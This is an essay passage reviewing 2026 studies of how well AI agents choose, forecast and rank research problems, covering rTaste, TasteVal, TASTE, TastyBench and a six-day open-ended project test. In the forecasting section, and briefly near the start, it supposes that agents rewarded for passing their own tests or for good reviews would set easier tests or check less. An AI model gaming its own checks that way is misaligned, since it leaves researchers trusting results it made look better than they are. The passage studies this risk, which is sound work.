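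Agents without careers may be more willing to report failure. In Research City, one lab published a numerical prediction that turned out to be wrong, and another reported that neither of its proposed remedies for a bias had worked. When Asaria and colleagues asked one group for a proof that may be out of reach, it reported where each method failed instead of inventing one. These are only a few examples, and the system's developers chose them. But a reliable record of failures would be useful even if the agents' questions were ordinary.

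This openness could disappear if developers began to reward agents for getting good reviews. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* warns that such rewards can push researchers to abandon uncertain questions and reviewers to check less, even if both groups would prefer a more productive community. Research City's designers can set the proportion of "mavericks", who propose risky work, and decide whether a well-executed negative result counts as a success in an agent's record. They describe their current settings as starting points and don't yet know which settings lead to better research.

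## How well do today's agents choose research problems when tested?

Developers have mostly scored self-directed agents on their results. In 2026, several groups tested the agents' judgment about what to try. The tests asked agents to propose experiments, forecast their results, rank ideas, or decide what to do next on a question someone else had set. Agents do fairly well at forecasting and at designing experiments to improve a fixed score. They do worse at picking the best idea or rescuing a failing project. None of these tests let an agent set a whole research agenda and then checked whether the agenda was good.

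The tests also don't show whether a self-generated curriculum improves a model's choice of problems, because they compare finished models, most of them commercial, that differ in many ways besides how they were trained. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, one on tasks it sets itself and the other on tasks collected by people, and give both the same test.

### What agents propose after reading a paper

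Kanke's *rTaste* comes closest to testing problem choice, because Kanke gave the agents no research question. Kanke chose seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for an agent to copy. An agent read a paper and its code, searched the literature, and proposed five small experiments to show whether a line of research deserved more investment. It also had to state in advance what result would count as a pass, such as one method beating another by at least 5 percentage points.

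Six models each worked on every paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies with two proposers, a critic and a lead. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the model's provider refused the request, and the other 83 produced 415 experiments. Separate copies of two models then tried to carry out all of them, with up to 45 minutes on one machine per attempt, and succeeded with 412. Three models judged whether each experiment was valid, followed its plan and had research value, and two searched for earlier work that had already answered its question.

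By these judgments, 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) were sound, valuable and new. The share was about three in five for the four larger models and about one in five for the two smaller ones.

Most of the ideas were predictable, however. Of the completed experiments, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a direction that the paper had only suggested. Kanke had each model list ten obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 44% of the proposals matched something on these lists. For one paper, the larger models wrote down the same check first in all eight of their runs. The model reviewers judged that only 73 experiments, or 18%, were sound, valuable and new and went beyond the paper in a way that few other researchers would have suggested.

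This fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents stay close to the papers they start from. But the models differed a lot. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered both beyond the paper and non-obvious. Working as a team made less difference than the choice of model. Out of five experiments, teams produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than a single researcher did (95% interval −0.10 to 1.52), and they cost about $24 per run compared with $15.

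It's hard to say whether 18% is a poor result, because Kanke didn't ask any people to propose experiments from the same papers. Many doctoral students would probably start with the obvious follow-ups too. No human checked the judgments of value and novelty either. When Kanke had another model insert a known flaw into each of ten experiments, the auditing models caught eight. They can therefore recognise many faulty experiments, but it is less clear whether they can recognise important ones.

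### Forecasting the results

Before any experiment ran, the agents forecast the probability that each would pass. Kanke scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails.

The agents had an error score of 0.192, about a fifth lower than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers.

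The agents' own reading and searching didn't measurably improve their forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, forecast almost as well. The agents' advantage was 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of six such copies gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents achieved with their own experiments.

One possible reason is that the plans already contained most of what the agents had learned, since each plan had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out. Another may be that Kanke's agents had only papers and code to read, with no results of their own. Wang and colleagues found that records of real experiments greatly improve a model's predictions.

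A pass is also not a good sign that an agent chose well. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed in only 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, largely because they set stricter tests. The GPT models usually required the whole margin of error to clear the threshold, while the Claude models usually required only the measured value to clear it. A developer who rewarded agents for passing their own tests would therefore teach them to set easier ones. Across all six models, half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

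*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict an experiment's score, rather than a probability, from the scores of earlier experiments in the same project. A naive forecaster would predict the last score again, while even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because training involves chance. On 1,173 experiments, the best models had closed about half the gap between these two forecasters' errors. If progress continues at the same rate, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

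So models have some ability to judge ideas in advance. Earlier studies also found that models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). But a model can correctly forecast the result of an experiment that nobody needs, so forecasting mostly tests its judgment of feasibility.

### Picking the best idea

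Kanke's agents also ranked their five experiments by how much each was worth pursuing. In 38% of runs, their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, nearly twice the 20% expected from a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because the experiment each agent wrote down first did about as well. The agents' first choice beat it by only 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

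Agents tended to list obvious experiments first. The first experiment on the list matched an obvious follow-up in 61% of runs, and the fifth did in 35%. When the agents ranked their lists, they put the first-listed experiment at the top 47% of the time. They also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. The top-ranked experiment passed in 47% of runs and the bottom-ranked one in 29%.

The auditors also tended to give higher ranks to obvious experiments and to ones that had passed, so some of the agents' apparent skill may be a preference they share with the auditors. But the agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. Kanke suggests giving agents a limited budget to divide among their own proposals and comparing their decisions with those of people who have the same budget.

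*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models directly with experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field, with six months to four years of experience, scored them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, just above the range that chance could produce on a test of this size. Every other model was within that range.

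The models did particularly badly when both proposals addressed the same question. They seemed to favour the one that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A model that puts too much weight on answering the question as asked may also struggle to notice when the question is a poor one.

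The experts' judgments were also an unreliable standard. Before discussion, they agreed with researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% applies to pairs selected for being clear, and it measures agreement. Nobody carried out the preferred projects to see whether they would work. Opinions about untested ideas can mislead. Kanke describes two studies led by Chenglei Si in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out.

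*TastyBench* judged projects by citations instead of expert opinion. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by how fast they gained citations over 15 months. It then described each paper as a project idea, without the results, and asked models which of two projects to pursue. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly, even when they were told that citations were the only goal.

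Even a general model without citation training did well in the tests of the citation-trained judge, but those tests may have been easier. The pairs had very different citation counts, and the models read abstracts that could mention results. The *TastyBench* papers came from one narrow area, and all had at least 20 citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.525, when it read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. So models may be much better at recognising a success from a finished paper than from a plan. *TastyBench* also tested older models, and with only 38 papers a correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. It has no scores from people, so *TastyBench* concludes only that the models' taste is not superhuman.

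In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas, and checked whether later papers pursued them. They ran this test 624 times across 52 topics. Qwen2.5, an older open model, scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, which made them easier for later papers to match. Even a precise forecast would show that a model knows where a field is going, not that it can tell which idea is best. For example, during the rush into cancer genes in the 1980s, an agent could have scored well by proposing another oncogene project.

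### Designing experiments for a goal somebody else has set

Agents look much stronger when they have a fixed goal. In the main part of *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with 24 human experts on eight machine learning tasks, such as selecting training data. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

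Each project could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how many of those hours a model needed to match the score of the best expert on the task. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

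The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 model submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, so the tasks probably didn't require much originality. The best experts showed better judgment about noise. They first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

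One variation hid how the work would be scored, which made it more like ordinary research. Claude Opus 5 had to decide for itself how to measure progress, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, with only four tasks, and the experts weren't tested under the same condition. But it suggests that part of the agents' strength comes from having success defined for them. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste and acknowledge that *TasteVal* doesn't measure it.

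Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares next steps proposed by Claude models with the ones researchers took. The company searched real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic then showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better.

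Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, won 64%, with a margin of error of about eight points. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

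The two sets can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose every decision belongs to one set or the other, and Mythos Preview would win 64% of the comparisons in the first and 20% in the second. If a share w of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model wins half of all comparisons when

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.5,

which gives w ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to be going astray in about two thirds of their decisions before the model did as well as they did overall.

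The 20% figure shows that the judge didn't simply prefer other Claudes. But nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The decisions were also all tactical. A researcher had already decided that the crashing run was worth investigating, and the model only had to suggest how.

### Six days on an unpublished question

A series of good next steps doesn't necessarily make a good project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects. They took the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about how the "personas" that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it is meant for.

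An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with $3,000 for model use, extra money for processors, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could search the web, start helper agents and request reviews from several AI tools. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's two papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering themselves, repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete manuscripts. The only interventions were help with a bug in the agent software and a request to make the writing clearer. The agents' opening ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches in them, but the projects went wrong later.

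| Failure | What happened | Judgment or execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the standard for publication | The agents drew broad conclusions from small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand | Judgment |
| Uncreative response to criticism | They added caveats instead of designing a stronger study | Judgment |
| Failure to start again | One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another | Judgment |
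| Poor use of time and money | Both agents left more than half of the model budget unspent | Some of each |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used its paid review | Execution |

The agents gave up on individual ideas too quickly but never gave up on whole projects. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Agents in ResearchGym similarly kept trying variations of one idea. A good supervisor might have told these agents to repeat the first test with better data before dropping the hypothesis.

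The agents did receive much of this advice. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the later human reviewers. But it mixed serious problems with minor ones, and the agents treated them about equally. More criticism of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected good ones too.

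Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. NeurIPS committees disagree about many papers, but these scores were well below borderline. The task required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed, which may have encouraged weak negative results.

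Another model had similar failures. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the agent found more realistic data but still ran experiments that were too small, and it made no new contribution. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, might do better, but *TasteVal* doesn't show that, because its tasks gave agents a score to improve.

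### Who sets the research agenda

In all of these tests, people chose at least the starting paper or the general subject. An agent that sets an agenda would have to decide which subjects deserve years of work and how to divide money among them. The best available evidence on whether agents do this is METR's *Frontier risk report* of May 2026, which Kanke cites. The report found no evidence that the four developers it covered relied on agents for either decision.

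This evidence describes how agents are used, which may not reflect how well they can choose problems. A company might keep such decisions for people because it wants someone to be accountable, even if an agent would choose equally well. The report covers February and March 2026, so it predates the newest models. Finding no evidence of reliance is also weaker than finding that it never happens. Researchers who ask an agent for ideas every morning could be letting its suggestions set their agenda to some extent without formally handing over any decisions.

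Anthropic's own account is consistent with METR's finding. In an AI safety project it published in April 2026, Claude agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.
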